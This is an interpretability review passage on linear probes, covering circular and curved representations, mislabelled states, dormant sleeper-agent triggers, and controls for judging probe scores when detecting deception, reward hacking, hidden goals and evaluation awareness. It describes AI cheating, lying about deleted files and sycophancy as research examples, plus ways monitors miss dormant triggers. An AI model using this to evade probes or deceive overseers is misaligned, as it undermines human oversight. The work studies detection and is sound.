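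Researchers could test the method on a model organism with a known hidden goal by suppressing the same kind of features and asking the model about that goal and several it doesn't have. If the model confessed only to its own goal, the features would plausibly control its honesty about itself. If it confessed to all of them, claims of experience obtained this way would be very weak evidence of experience.

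## Which states are stored in forms a linear probe misses?

When a linear probe fails, the model may not represent the state at all, or it may represent it in a form that one weighted sum at one token can't read. A developer whose probe finds nothing needs to know which. The strong linear representation hypothesis, which holds that every concept has its own direction, would rule out the second explanation. Researchers know of several exceptions to the hypothesis, but some of them barely hinder a linear probe.

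The hypothesis combines several assumptions, three of which Bushnaq separates in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*: that each concept a model uses is a single number, that a weighted sum of the activation recovers that number, and that the activation is just the sum of all the concepts' directions. A linear probe needs the second assumption to hold only for the state it is supposed to read.

### Days in a circle

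Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) describe the best-known exception in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They grouped related sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and found that the activations for the days of the week lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. The months also form a circle.

If the days of the week are spaced equally around a circle, about 51° apart, with Monday at 0°, each day's position consists of two numbers, the cosine and the sine of its angle.

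| Day | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 51° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 103° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 154° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 206° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 257° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 309° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

A probe with the direction (1, 0) scores each day by its cosine. With a threshold of 0, it separates Sunday, Monday and Tuesday from the other four days, but it can't identify the day, because Tuesday and Sunday get the same score. The direction (0, 1) scores each day by its sine. This gives seven different scores, but Tuesday's is only 0.19 below Wednesday's, so a little noise would mix them up. The two directions together identify the day. For example, a cosine of 0.62 means Tuesday or Sunday, and a negative sine then means Sunday.

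Engels and colleagues trained a two-direction probe of this kind, then used it to test whether models rely on the circle. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "Two days from Monday is", moved the activation at the day's name to another day's place on the circle, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the other day's whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circle but solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, so a model can have the circle without being able to do the arithmetic.

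Seven yes-or-no linear probes, one for each day, could identify every day on the circle. The probe for Monday can use the direction (1, 0) with a threshold of 0.8, since no other day scores above 0.62. Monday scores only 0.38 more than its neighbours, a narrower margin than the 0.85 that separates the two parts of the week in the earlier example. No linear probe could use these two numbers to separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest, because a straight line can only cut a circle into two unbroken arcs. Engels and colleagues regard the circle as linear in the sense that it lies in a flat plane, and deny only that one direction is enough.

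They also thought the circle might be continuous, because "very late on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and concluded that the days behave more like seven separate states. Clock times moved a day's activation around the circle by at most 6.3°, about as far as phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60° apart. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push along a direction mostly outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but not as a position between days on the circle.

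Gupta and colleagues also wrote prompts that could refer to either of two days. The activation usually stayed at the angle of one of the two days and moved 21 to 27% closer to the centre. So the angle indicates the day, and the distance from the centre partly reflects how definite the day is.

Their results on ordinary web text suggest a more practical difficulty. The text before a day's name shifted all seven days' positions in the same direction, so activations for any one day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius. Gupta and colleagues reduced this to 0.23 by putting all seven days into each passage and subtracting the passage's average. A probe reading a single passage can't do that, so the shift may cause it more trouble than the circular arrangement does, unless it can correct for the shift using other numbers in the activation. The researchers also haven't yet repeated the tests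 on a concept that varies smoothly, such as colour, rather than one made up of separate items, like days.

### Curves that one direction can read

A linear probe can succeed even on a strongly curved representation. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives only tokens, so it has to keep count of the characters in the current line. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages followed a twisting curve that needed six dimensions to capture 95% of its variation, yet a linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985.

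A linear probe can read a count even when the model stores it along a curve. On a spiral staircase, each step faces a different way, but a climber's height alone gives the number of steps climbed. A linear probe reads something like the height and ignores the turning. Gurnee and colleagues think the curve is a compromise, because a single dimension would leave neighbouring counts too hard to tell apart, while a separate dimension for every count would take up too many of the activation's dimensions.

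The curve matters more for steering, because pushing an activation along a straight direction can take it off the curve. To change the model's apparent count, the researchers instead swapped the activation's position in the six dimensions for the average position at another count, which changed where the model broke the line.

When the model decides whether to start a new line, the relevant quantities are in a form that suits a linear probe. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the line already has 42, leaving 8. The word "tin" with its space needs 4, and "aluminum" needs 9. The model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in parts of the activation that are nearly at right angles, so a weighted sum can subtract one from the other. This gives 4 − 8 = −4 for "tin", which fits, and 9 − 8 = 1 for "aluminum", which doesn't. A threshold between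 these values is enough to make the decision.

Curves also appear for something closer to belief. *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* reports experiments in which Llama 3.2 1B read a list of random integers and predicted the next one. The model's activations traced curved paths as researchers varied the distribution that produced the integers.

### Othello and the wrong labels

A linear probe can miss a state that the model stores linearly if researchers label the wrong property. This happened with a small model trained on Othello moves. In 2022, Kenneth Li and co-authors found that nonlinear probes read the colour of a piece much better than linear ones, so the model seemed to store the board nonlinearly. In 2023, Neel Nanda and co-authors got linear probes to work by labelling each piece as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white.

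The new labels fit the model's task better because the legal moves depend on which pieces belong to the player about to move, whatever their colour. Suppose one number in the activation records which player owns a piece and another records whose turn it is.

| Player to move | Owner of the piece | Activation (owner, turn) | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move | (1, 1) | Black |
| Black | Opponent | (−1, 1) | White |
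| White | Player to move | (1, −1) | White |
| White | Opponent | (−1, −1) | Black |

A probe for the owner needs only the first number. But a piece is black when the two numbers match and white when they differ, which no weighted sum can detect. With weights a and b, black pieces score a + b or −(a + b), and white pieces score a − b or −(a − b). Both pairs are symmetrical around zero, so if the four cases are equally common, the AUROC for colour is exactly 0.5 whatever the weights.

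Two neurons are enough to work out the colour:

max(0, owner − turn) + max(0, turn − owner)

This gives 2 for white pieces and 0 for black ones. A nonlinear probe can do this calculation itself, so its success doesn't show that the model ever represents colour. The model could also do the calculation in a single layer, and a linear probe on the next layer would then read the colour easily. Perhaps the model doesn't do this because it doesn't need the colour for its later calculations.

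*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that a network that consistently treats two kinds of input differently must separate them linearly at some layer, because a neuron in a simple network responds to a weighted sum of its inputs, much as a linear probe does. The proof covers simpler networks than transformers and assumes that a single neuron responds to only one of the two kinds. The colour example doesn't meet that assumption, since neither neuron responds to all the white pieces and the separation appears only when the next layer adds their outputs. Still, the argument gives some reason to expect that a state which controls a model's behaviour will be linearly readable somewhere, perhaps only briefly.

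Wrong labels also delayed the research on line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues first trained probes without checking which features the model used, and made little progress. In hindsight, they were probing for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. They found better labels by tracing which features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, led the model to break the line in one prompt.

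Researchers can easily make the same mistake with states that matter for safety. In the coding experiments by Jiang and colleagues, a probe ranked attempts to cheat below honest work when only successful cheating was labelled as cheating. A model may also represent "someone will grade this answer" and "this situation is invented" separately, with no single representation of "being tested". A probe trained on a mixture of the two could fail even if each had its own clear direction. Before concluding that a model lacks a state, researchers should try labels based on what the model would need to know to do its task.

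### How common are the exceptions?

Nobody has a reliable count of the states that language models store in forms a linear probe misses. Engels and colleagues sorted GPT-2's features into 1,000 clusters and measured how hard each one was to split into one-dimensional parts. The clusters for days, months and years all ranked in the top 30, but the researchers found few others that they could interpret. They couldn't tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them, partly because the method examined only two dimensions at a time.

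Researchers have since reported circles, helices or other curved structures for numbers, colours and character counts, and Gurnee and colleagues found similar curves for a variety of ordered concepts. All of these have an order or a cycle, unlike yes-or-no states such as lying. That may be partly because researchers have mostly looked for curves in such concepts. A researcher can draw the curve for character counts because the counts run from 1 to 150, but nobody knows how to order possible goals. The lack of known curved structures for goals and intentions is therefore weak evidence that models store them as simple directions.

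### Information spread over tokens and layers

A probe that reads one activation can also miss a linear representation if the information is spread over several tokens, because each token has its own activation. Spreading the computation over a model's components doesn't by itself cause this problem. For example, many attention heads contribute to the curve that represents character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they all add their output to the residual stream, where a probe can read the total.

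Suppose deception raises a probe's score at every token by half a standard deviation. The AUROC at a single token is only about 0.64. If the noise is independent across tokens, averaging the scores of 16 tokens quadruples the signal-to-noise ratio and raises the AUROC to about 0.92.

Averaging works badly when the signal is brief. If deception raises the score by five standard deviations at just one token in 100, the average over all the tokens gives an AUROC of only about 0.64 again, but the highest single score gives about 0.99. A developer who doesn't know which pattern to expect can train a probe to choose the tokens. An attention-based probe has two directions, one (q) for how relevant a token is and one (v) for what it indicates:

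score = Σ wₜ (v · xₜ), where wₜ = exp(q · xₜ) / Σ exp(q · xₛ)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, and the sum over s includes every token, so the weights wₜ add up to 1. Suppose three tokens have relevance 0, 0 and 3 and readings 1, −1 and 4. The third token gets a weight of about 0.91, so the final score is about 3.6, compared with 1.3 for a plain average.

How much this recovers varies between tasks. Jiang and colleagues' probe with learned token weights detected reward hacking in a new coding environment far better than their main probe did. But in Hollinsworth and colleagues' main test on hidden goals, linear probes at the last token did nearly as well as the axial probe, so the last token seems to have held most of the relevant information.

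An attention-based probe still adds up separate readings of each token, so it may miss a state that consists of a relation between tokens. An agent might write "I can't open that file" and, much later, "I have now edited the file". Neither sentence is suspicious alone. If the model connects them, a later activation may record the contradiction. If it doesn't, only a more complex probe that compares tokens could find the contradiction, and then the probe would be making the inference instead of the model.

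A direction may not mean the same thing in every layer. Engels and colleagues trained a circular probe on layer 8 of Mistral 7B, and it had almost no effect when they used it to change the day at layer 6. But a probe fitted within the plane that the sparse autoencoder had found at layer 8 worked well at layer 6. The circle itself evidently persisted between the layers, and the ordinary probe had fitted something specific to layer 8. A probe's failure at a neighbouring layer is thus poor evidence that the model has changed how it represents the state. Probes that give each layer its own weights avoid this problem but have more weights to fit.

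### Dispositions without a current trace

Better probes can't help when the activations don't differ. Calling glass fragile means that it would break if dropped, not that anything is happening to it now. A model can likewise be disposed to behave badly in a situation it hasn't yet met.

The simplest case is a neuron that responds only to a cue. Let c measure how strongly the cue is present, and suppose the neuron adds the following to the residual stream:

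max(0, c − 1) × v

When c is 3, the neuron adds 2v, which may start the harmful behaviour and which a probe could read. When c is 0, it adds nothing, so every later activation is the same as in a model without the neuron. The disposition is in the weights, but a probe's score depends only on the activation, so any probe, linear or not, must then give the two models the same score.

In practice, narrow fine-tuning can leave traces even on unrelated text, as it did in the model trained on false facts about baking. Such traces can reveal a disposition, but a model can have the disposition without them. The probe on Anthropic's sleeper agent reacted to the year 2024 when the request was for code but not when it was for something else. A monitor that checks every reply might catch such a model when the cue appears, but testing before release would miss it if none of the test prompts contained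 the cue.

Asking a model about a disposition can create a new activation to read, even if no one has found the trigger. This works only if the model encodes the fact that it has the disposition.

A goal may also be no more than a pattern in behaviour. A chatbot might tend to end its replies with a question, leave out a useful detail and suggest another topic, and an observer might say that its goal is to keep people talking. But training could have rewarded each habit separately, without the model representing longer conversations as a goal. Probes might detect each habit just before it appears, but there would be no single state behind all three. If there were one, steering along its direction should change all three habits together, and the model should also find new ways to prolong a conversation when the old ones stopped working. The maze agent that picked up useless keys could be a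 case of either kind.

These cases are harder to count than circular representations, because a failed probe looks the same whether the state is absent, dormant or present only as a pattern. The model organisms show that dormant dispositions are possible, but they don't show how often ordinary training produces them.

### Do cleaner neurons make states easier to read?

A disposition stored in the weights would be much easier to find if researchers could understand a model's individual neurons. Each neuron in the multi-layer perceptron computes one number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. For years, most researchers thought neurons couldn't usefully be studied one by one, because the same neuron often responds to unrelated inputs. They usually explained this by superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts in its activations than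 it has neurons.

Several groups challenged this view in 2026. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoder features. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% of these in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job and on how far one looks into weak activations. Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested written descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could tell text on which the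 neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to both a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which is encouraging for probes that combine layers.

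Neurons that are easier to interpret don't make more states linearly readable, because a linear probe can already use any direction, including one that combines thousands of neurons. Researchers found truth directions while most of the field still thought individual neurons were hopeless to interpret. And a neuron that clearly fires on passages about cheating may not fire when the model itself cheats.

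Even when individual neurons are clean, a state may be stored across many of them. Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons per token, though a smaller share of their neurons. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of them represent something related to the fact.

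Clean neurons offer a way to start without labels. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they add, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally detected it better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Where good labels exist, an ordinary probe is still the better choice. For a state nobody can label, a neuron with a suitable description would at least give researchers something to test.

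Examining neurons may be most useful for finding dispositions. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model, and used the differences to help an auditor find hidden behaviours from the weights. Some of their model organisms had planted triggers, which might never fire while an activation probe is running. The comparison requires a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning, which developers have but outsiders may not. They also examined models that had been through "unlearning", training meant to remove hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a model that fails every test of that knowledge may still contain it.

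## When a probe scores well, what has it found?

A linear probe can miss a state that a model represents. It can also score well by detecting information that the model doesn't use, or something other than the state the probe is named after.

### How much can a probe learn by itself?

Each activation in Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 numbers, so a linear probe has 8,192 weights and a threshold to adjust. Suppose a researcher collects 1,200 activations and labels each one by flipping a coin. If the activations are in general position, meaning roughly that none is an exact mixture of the others, some set of weights will fit all 1,200 labels. The same is true of three activations with two numbers each. If the three points don't lie on a line, a straight line can separate the two labels, however they were assigned.

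A perfect score on the training examples is therefore no evidence that the model represents anything. The probe would be right about half the time on new examples labeled by new coin flips, so only scores on held-out examples count as evidence.

Even a held-out test can mislead if its examples share something with the training examples that a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for the part of speech of each word, using 45 categories. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random category and kept it the same in every sentence. ELMo can't represent categories that the researchers made up, so a probe can succeed only by recognising individual words and memorising their categories. Most words in the test sentences also appear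 in the training sentences, so memorising works on held-out text too. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

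The three probes do equally well on the real task, but the large network could have learned almost any assignment of categories to words. Even the linear probe learned much of the made-up assignment.

The same problem can arise with states that matter for safety, such as evaluation awareness. Suppose researchers train a probe for it on prompts from ten benchmarks and ten collections of real requests, splitting the prompts at random into training and test sets. As a control, they could label each of the 20 collections "test" or "deployment" at random and train a probe on those labels. If that probe still does well on held-out prompts, it can recognise the collections, and a high score on the real labels is weak evidence that a probe has found evaluation awareness. The researchers would have to hold out whole collections instead.

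*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies a control of this kind to current models. Its probes predict which of a model's hidden states will succeed on a task. Success rates differ between positions, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but randomizes which states are labeled successful. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases. Their average advantage in AUROC was 0.284 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.263 on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

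Selectivity is hard to interpret. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that Hewitt and Liang's control task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in the control task it has one category everywhere, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights, so it depends on how easily the activations reveal which word is present, as well as on the probe. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers is consistent with this. Their linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on the second layer than on the first, but 5.4 points more selective, perhaps because individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer.

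Random labels are also too weak a control when two sets of text differ in many ways at once. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has already seen a benchmark, requires a comparison with the strongest classifier researchers can build from surface differences between the sets as well. A probe that relies on the layout of exam questions would easily beat the random-label control but should fail this comparison.

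A difference-of-means direction applied unchanged to a new dataset can't have memorised that dataset, so the main concern is that many other directions would score as well. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares such directions with random directions and ones built from random labels, accounting for the spread of each control's scores. Suppose a probe's AUROC is 0.80 and random directions average 0.50. If the random directions' standard deviation is 0.05, the probe is six standard deviations above their average, which is unlikely to be luck. If it is 0.20, the probe is only 1.5 standard deviations above, and many random directions will match it. On Anthropic's sleeper agent, the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953, so a high AUROC was weak evidence that a particular direction meant anything.

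### Combinations nobody expected to find

A probe can pass all of these controls and still detect a feature that seems to be of no use to the model. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) found this with exclusive-or combinations, which are true when exactly one of two conditions holds. He put "Alice:" in front of half his statements about cities and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Half the statements also contained "not". A linear probe on LLaMA-2-13B identified almost perfectly which texts contained exactly one of "Alice" and "not".

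To see why this is surprising, suppose one number in the activation is 1 for "Alice" and 0 for "Bob", and another is 1 if the text contains "not" and 0 otherwise. The four kinds of text are the corners of a square: (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Exactly one condition holds at the opposite corners (1, 0) and (0, 1). As with the colours of Othello pieces, no weighted sum of the two numbers can separate these corners from the other two. A linear probe can get at most three corners right, for an accuracy of 75%.

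The probe can do better only if something else in the activation differs between the two pairs of corners. But it is hard to see why a model would compute whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" is present. If models did this for every set of properties, 30 properties would produce more than a billion combinations.

Marks and the people who replied to his post considered several explanations:

- The combination might appear by chance, because a large network mixes its inputs in so many ways.
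- A model might track many useful things that are each slightly correlated with the combination, and a probe could add up these weak signals. Marks considered this the most likely explanation.
- Computing one property might interfere with computing another. If two properties share some attention heads, the activation for "Alice" could differ slightly when "not" is present, and a probe needs only a consistent difference.
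- A model might compute many combinations early on because some of them will turn out to be useful. Combining "not" with the rest of a sentence, for instance, is often necessary to understand it.

To test the first explanation, Marks shuffled the numbers within LLaMA-2-13B's weights, which destroyed what the model had learned but kept many of the weights' statistical properties. A probe could still read "Alice" and "not" separately, but its accuracy on their combination no longer exceeded 75%. This suggests the combination comes from training rather than from the network's size alone. The test doesn't distinguish between the other explanations, and more than one could be true.

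It is also unclear how general the finding is. Another researcher tried to read the combination of "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews from a different model. The probes were over 90% accurate for each property, but no more than 75% accurate for the combination, which a probe can achieve without reading the combination at all. The researcher had low confidence in this result. Marks found such combinations in every case he checked, so they are common enough to worry about, but "arbitrary" may be too strong.

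The replies also revealed a problem with small held-out tests. On the shuffled model, a probe for truth was right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing. An uneven split between training and test data can cause this. Suppose ten statements mention India and five are true. If the five true ones and three false ones land in the training set, the two left for the test are both false, and a probe that has learned to associate India with truth gets both wrong. The very low accuracies didn't recur in a larger dataset of 10,000 texts. A score somewhat below chance on a few hundred examples may therefore come from the split rather than from a model representing something backwards.

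Exclusive-or combinations also help explain when truth probes transfer. The direction P, which separates true from false statements but reverses when they contain "not", is one such combination, of truth and negation. When no training statement contains "not", truth and the combination have identical labels, so the probe will use both. Suppose truth moves one number in the activation up or down by 1, and the combination moves another up or down by s. A difference-of-means probe then gives a true statement a score of 2 + 2s² if it doesn't contain "not" and 2 − 2s² if it does.

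If s is 0.5, the score falls from 2.5 to 1.5 and the probe still works. If s is 1, the score is 0 and the probe does no better than chance. If s is 2, the score is −6 and the probe's answers reverse. Most probes don't fail every time an irrelevant property changes, so most accidental combinations are probably weak. For example, a truth probe that Marks trained only on "Alice" statements worked well on "Bob" statements. But one strong combination is enough to reverse a probe's answers, and researchers can't list every property that happened to be constant in their training data.

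These results limit what we can conclude from high selectivity. Barez and colleagues write that it indicates a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". The probe for exactly one of "Alice" and "not" would have high selectivity, because random labels would be much harder to predict. The activations do encode the combination in that sense, but this gives no reason to think the model uses it.

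### When nobody can check the labels

All of these controls depend on the labels being right. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, and they describe several ways existing labels can be wrong.

Behaviour that looks strategic may be a habit. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications. It earned rewards for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, so the model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It might have been planning to conceal its reasons, or it might have acquired a habit of wording. They think the habit is more likely.

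A model may also treat a scenario as fiction. In one prompt from the MASK benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who has a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply described the agent's rigid posture and steady gaze, as a novel might. The benchmark labels the reply dishonest, but the model may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

Finally, a prompt can change what a model believes. When the system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, Smith and colleagues found it very difficult to make Gemini drop this identity. By contrast, models in MASK almost always dropped their roles when simply invited to stop role-playing. So Gemini may be honestly mistaken when it says "I am Qwen", even though it gives a different answer without the prompt.

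Wrong labels can make a worse detector look better. Suppose a benchmark has 100 transcripts labelled deceptive, but 80 are role-play and 20 are strategic deception. A detector that responds only to strategic deception ranks those 20 above the honest transcripts and scores the other 80 the same as the honest ones, so its AUROC is 0.2 + 0.8 / 2 = 0.6. A detector that responds only to role-play gets 0.8 + 0.2 / 2 = 0.9. A developer who trusts the benchmark will choose the second detector, which misses every case of strategic deception.

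The problem is worse for goals. Smith and colleagues say that knowing two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions helps an observer infer the third. Biologists can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety, so they can infer what it believes from what it does. Nobody knows which desires, if any, to assume for a language model. If a chatbot praises a weak essay, it might believe the essay is good, or it might believe the essay is weak and want to please the writer, earn a high rating or end the conversation. A researcher can check its belief by asking for a grade in a neutral setting, but that still leaves three possible goals. Smith and colleagues add that several descriptions of an agent's beliefs and goals may predict its behaviour equally well, and that there may be no fact about which one is right.

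To study emotions in people, researchers can compare self-reports with behaviour and bodily signs. A language model has no body, and its self-reports may not match its behaviour. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) studied this mismatch for risk-taking, which is easier to measure than an emotion. They used nine methods to build steering directions for risk-taking in four open models, then applied the same steering while the models answered a questionnaire about risk and while they performed a task that involved taking risks. Largely separate directions affected what the models reported and what they did. A probe trained on self-reports might therefore detect how a model describes itself but be of little use for predicting what it will do. Shiller's doubts about model introspection are another reason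 not to treat self-reports of emotion as labels.

One partial remedy is to detect lies instead of strategic deception, which removes the need to establish intent but still requires researchers to know what the model believes. Another is to label responses using the model's written reasoning. A clearly stated plan to deceive makes a good label, but a model that deceives without writing down its plan gets labelled honest, so a probe that detects only explicit talk of deception would score perfectly. Cooney and colleagues partly addressed this by checking that beliefs found in written reasoning also affected other tasks.

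Training a known belief or goal into a model gives researchers a better idea of what to look for, but they still have to check that the training worked. Smith and colleagues note that models sometimes fail to adopt a planted belief, especially an implausible one. They also suggest studying agents, whose actions can contradict their words. If an agent deletes a file and then says it kept the file, that is better evidence of a lie than a chatbot giving two different answers.

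None of this gives researchers a label for a lasting emotion. They could at least test whether imperfect signs of the emotion agree, such as events that should cause it, choices that should follow from it, and the model's reports of it. Agreement would make a probe's score more credible, though all the signs might still reflect only the model's knowledge of how people with that emotion behave.

A detector trained on flawed examples may still work on real strategic deception. Smith and colleagues accept this, but point out that nobody can currently test it. Without a test, a developer would struggle to justify an expensive step, such as pausing a deployment, based on a probe's score.

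### Does the model use what the probe reads?

Even with perfect labels, a probe may read information that the model doesn't use to produce its output. In *When and How Long?* (2026), a probe could read the day of the year from a model's activations during problems about the time between calendar dates, but erasing the probe's direction had no effect on the answers. The researchers then searched for what in the activations did affect the answers, and found a four-dimensional part at the same layer. Erasing it made the model's performance collapse. The angle between this part and the one the probe read was no different from the angle between two parts chosen at random. The probe had found something else that varied with the date information the model used.

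In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) asked which parts of a truth probe matter. They told Gemma-2-9B to give wrong answers to questions about factual statements. Just before the model answered, the probe could separate true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activation into features, then ranked the features by how closely they lined up with the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

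They then removed different sets of features and counted how many answers changed:

| What they removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 features closest to the probe's direction | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

Removing a larger set of 54 features that ranked high on both lists changed 27% of answers. The size of the change to the activation doesn't explain these differences. The 16 features closest to the probe's direction made up more than twice as much of the activation as the 16 features high on both lists, but removing them changed fewer answers.

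The paper shows that this truth direction does affect the output, despite the title. The results do count against using a probe's weights alone to decide which features matter. When Tiwari and colleagues also considered how strongly each feature was active, they found 16 features whose removal changed 17.6% of answers.

It is less clear that these features have anything to do with deception. On 800 statements, removing the features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, so the model became more inclined to say "False" rather than more honest. Even before the removal, it followed the instruction to answer incorrectly only about 60% of the time. Most of the evidence also comes from one layer of one model.

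Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, tested whether truth directions explain why a model's answers change when it plays a character. Models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families took on the persona of a European scholar living in 1500. They then said that 41 to 89% of the falsehoods people believed in 1500 were true, compared with 3 to 6% without the persona. The truth probes' scores for these falsehoods rose as well, but this alone doesn't show that the persona changes the answers by changing what the model represents as true.

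But removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0 to 13%. If a persona raised the share of falsehoods a model accepts from 5% to 60%, a 13% reduction in that effect would still leave the share at about 53%. Ghosh also tried a probe at the position where the model gives its answer. Its scores had correlations of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answers, but its direction accounted for only 1 to 18% of the effect. Ghosh is fairly confident that this holds across the four families but less sure of the mechanism, and he tested only linear probes.

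### What can erasing and steering establish?

If erasing a direction changes the output much more than erasing equally large random parts of the activation, the model was probably using something along that direction. If nothing changes, the model may have another copy of the information. Suppose it stores the same state in two numbers, both equal to 1, and acts whenever their sum is above 0.5. A probe could read the state from either number, but erasing one would leave a sum of 1, so the model would behave as before.

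Ghosh's result is open to this objection, since a model might represent the scholar's beliefs in several places. *When and How Long?* is more convincing because it identifies another part of the activation that the model does depend on. A researcher who erases a direction should also train a new probe on what remains. If the new probe can still read the state, unchanged behaviour doesn't show that the state is unused.

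Steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations, can show that the direction influences the output, but not that the model uses it in ordinary operation. Researchers usually add the same amount on every example, so they may only be pushing the model towards one answer. Jayabahu points out this limitation in his own experiments on secret bits. A better test replaces the part of the activation that represents one value of a state with the part for another value, then checks whether the answer changes to match. Engels and colleagues did this when they moved the representation of a day to another place on the circle.

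The best direction for reading a state may be a poor one for changing behaviour. Jayabahu prompted a Gemma model to deceive rivals and steered it with the truth probe trained on both allies and rivals. When the secret bit was 1, the share of truthful answers to rivals ranged only from 37% to 52%, depending on the strength of the steering. The probe trained only on allies was worse at reading the truth, but steering with it moved the share between 16% and 93%. The size of a probe's steering effect is therefore poor evidence of how accurate the probe is.

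### Does a monitor need a cause?

Someone who only wants a warning can reply that correlation is enough. A barometer helps predict storms even though moving its needle doesn't cause one. Smith and colleagues similarly say that a signal that is only a by-product of deception could still be useful to a detector. A monitor that reliably flags cheating would be valuable whether or not the model uses the direction the monitor reads.

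This reply is correct but incomplete, because the correlation also has to hold in situations that developers haven't tested. Evidence that the model depends on a signal gives some reason to expect this, since losing the signal would affect the behaviour, while a by-product could change without affecting it. But a causal role in one setting doesn't guarantee that the probe will work in another, and further training can make a state harder to read. A developer who wants a monitor may therefore learn more from testing it on new kinds of cases than from causal experiments. Developers need causal evidence when they want to change behaviour by altering a direction, or to claim that a state explains why the model acted as it did.

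### What to check, and in what order

Checking the labels first makes sense, because a mistake there undermines every later result. Experiments that alter the model can come last, since they take more work and only some claims depend on them.

1. What supplies the labels? They should record the state itself, or something that researchers have good reason to think goes with it. If they come from a prompt, the model may have treated the prompt as fiction.
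2. How different are the test examples from the training examples? They should come from other sources or topics, and researchers should have chosen the layer, tokens and threshold without using them.
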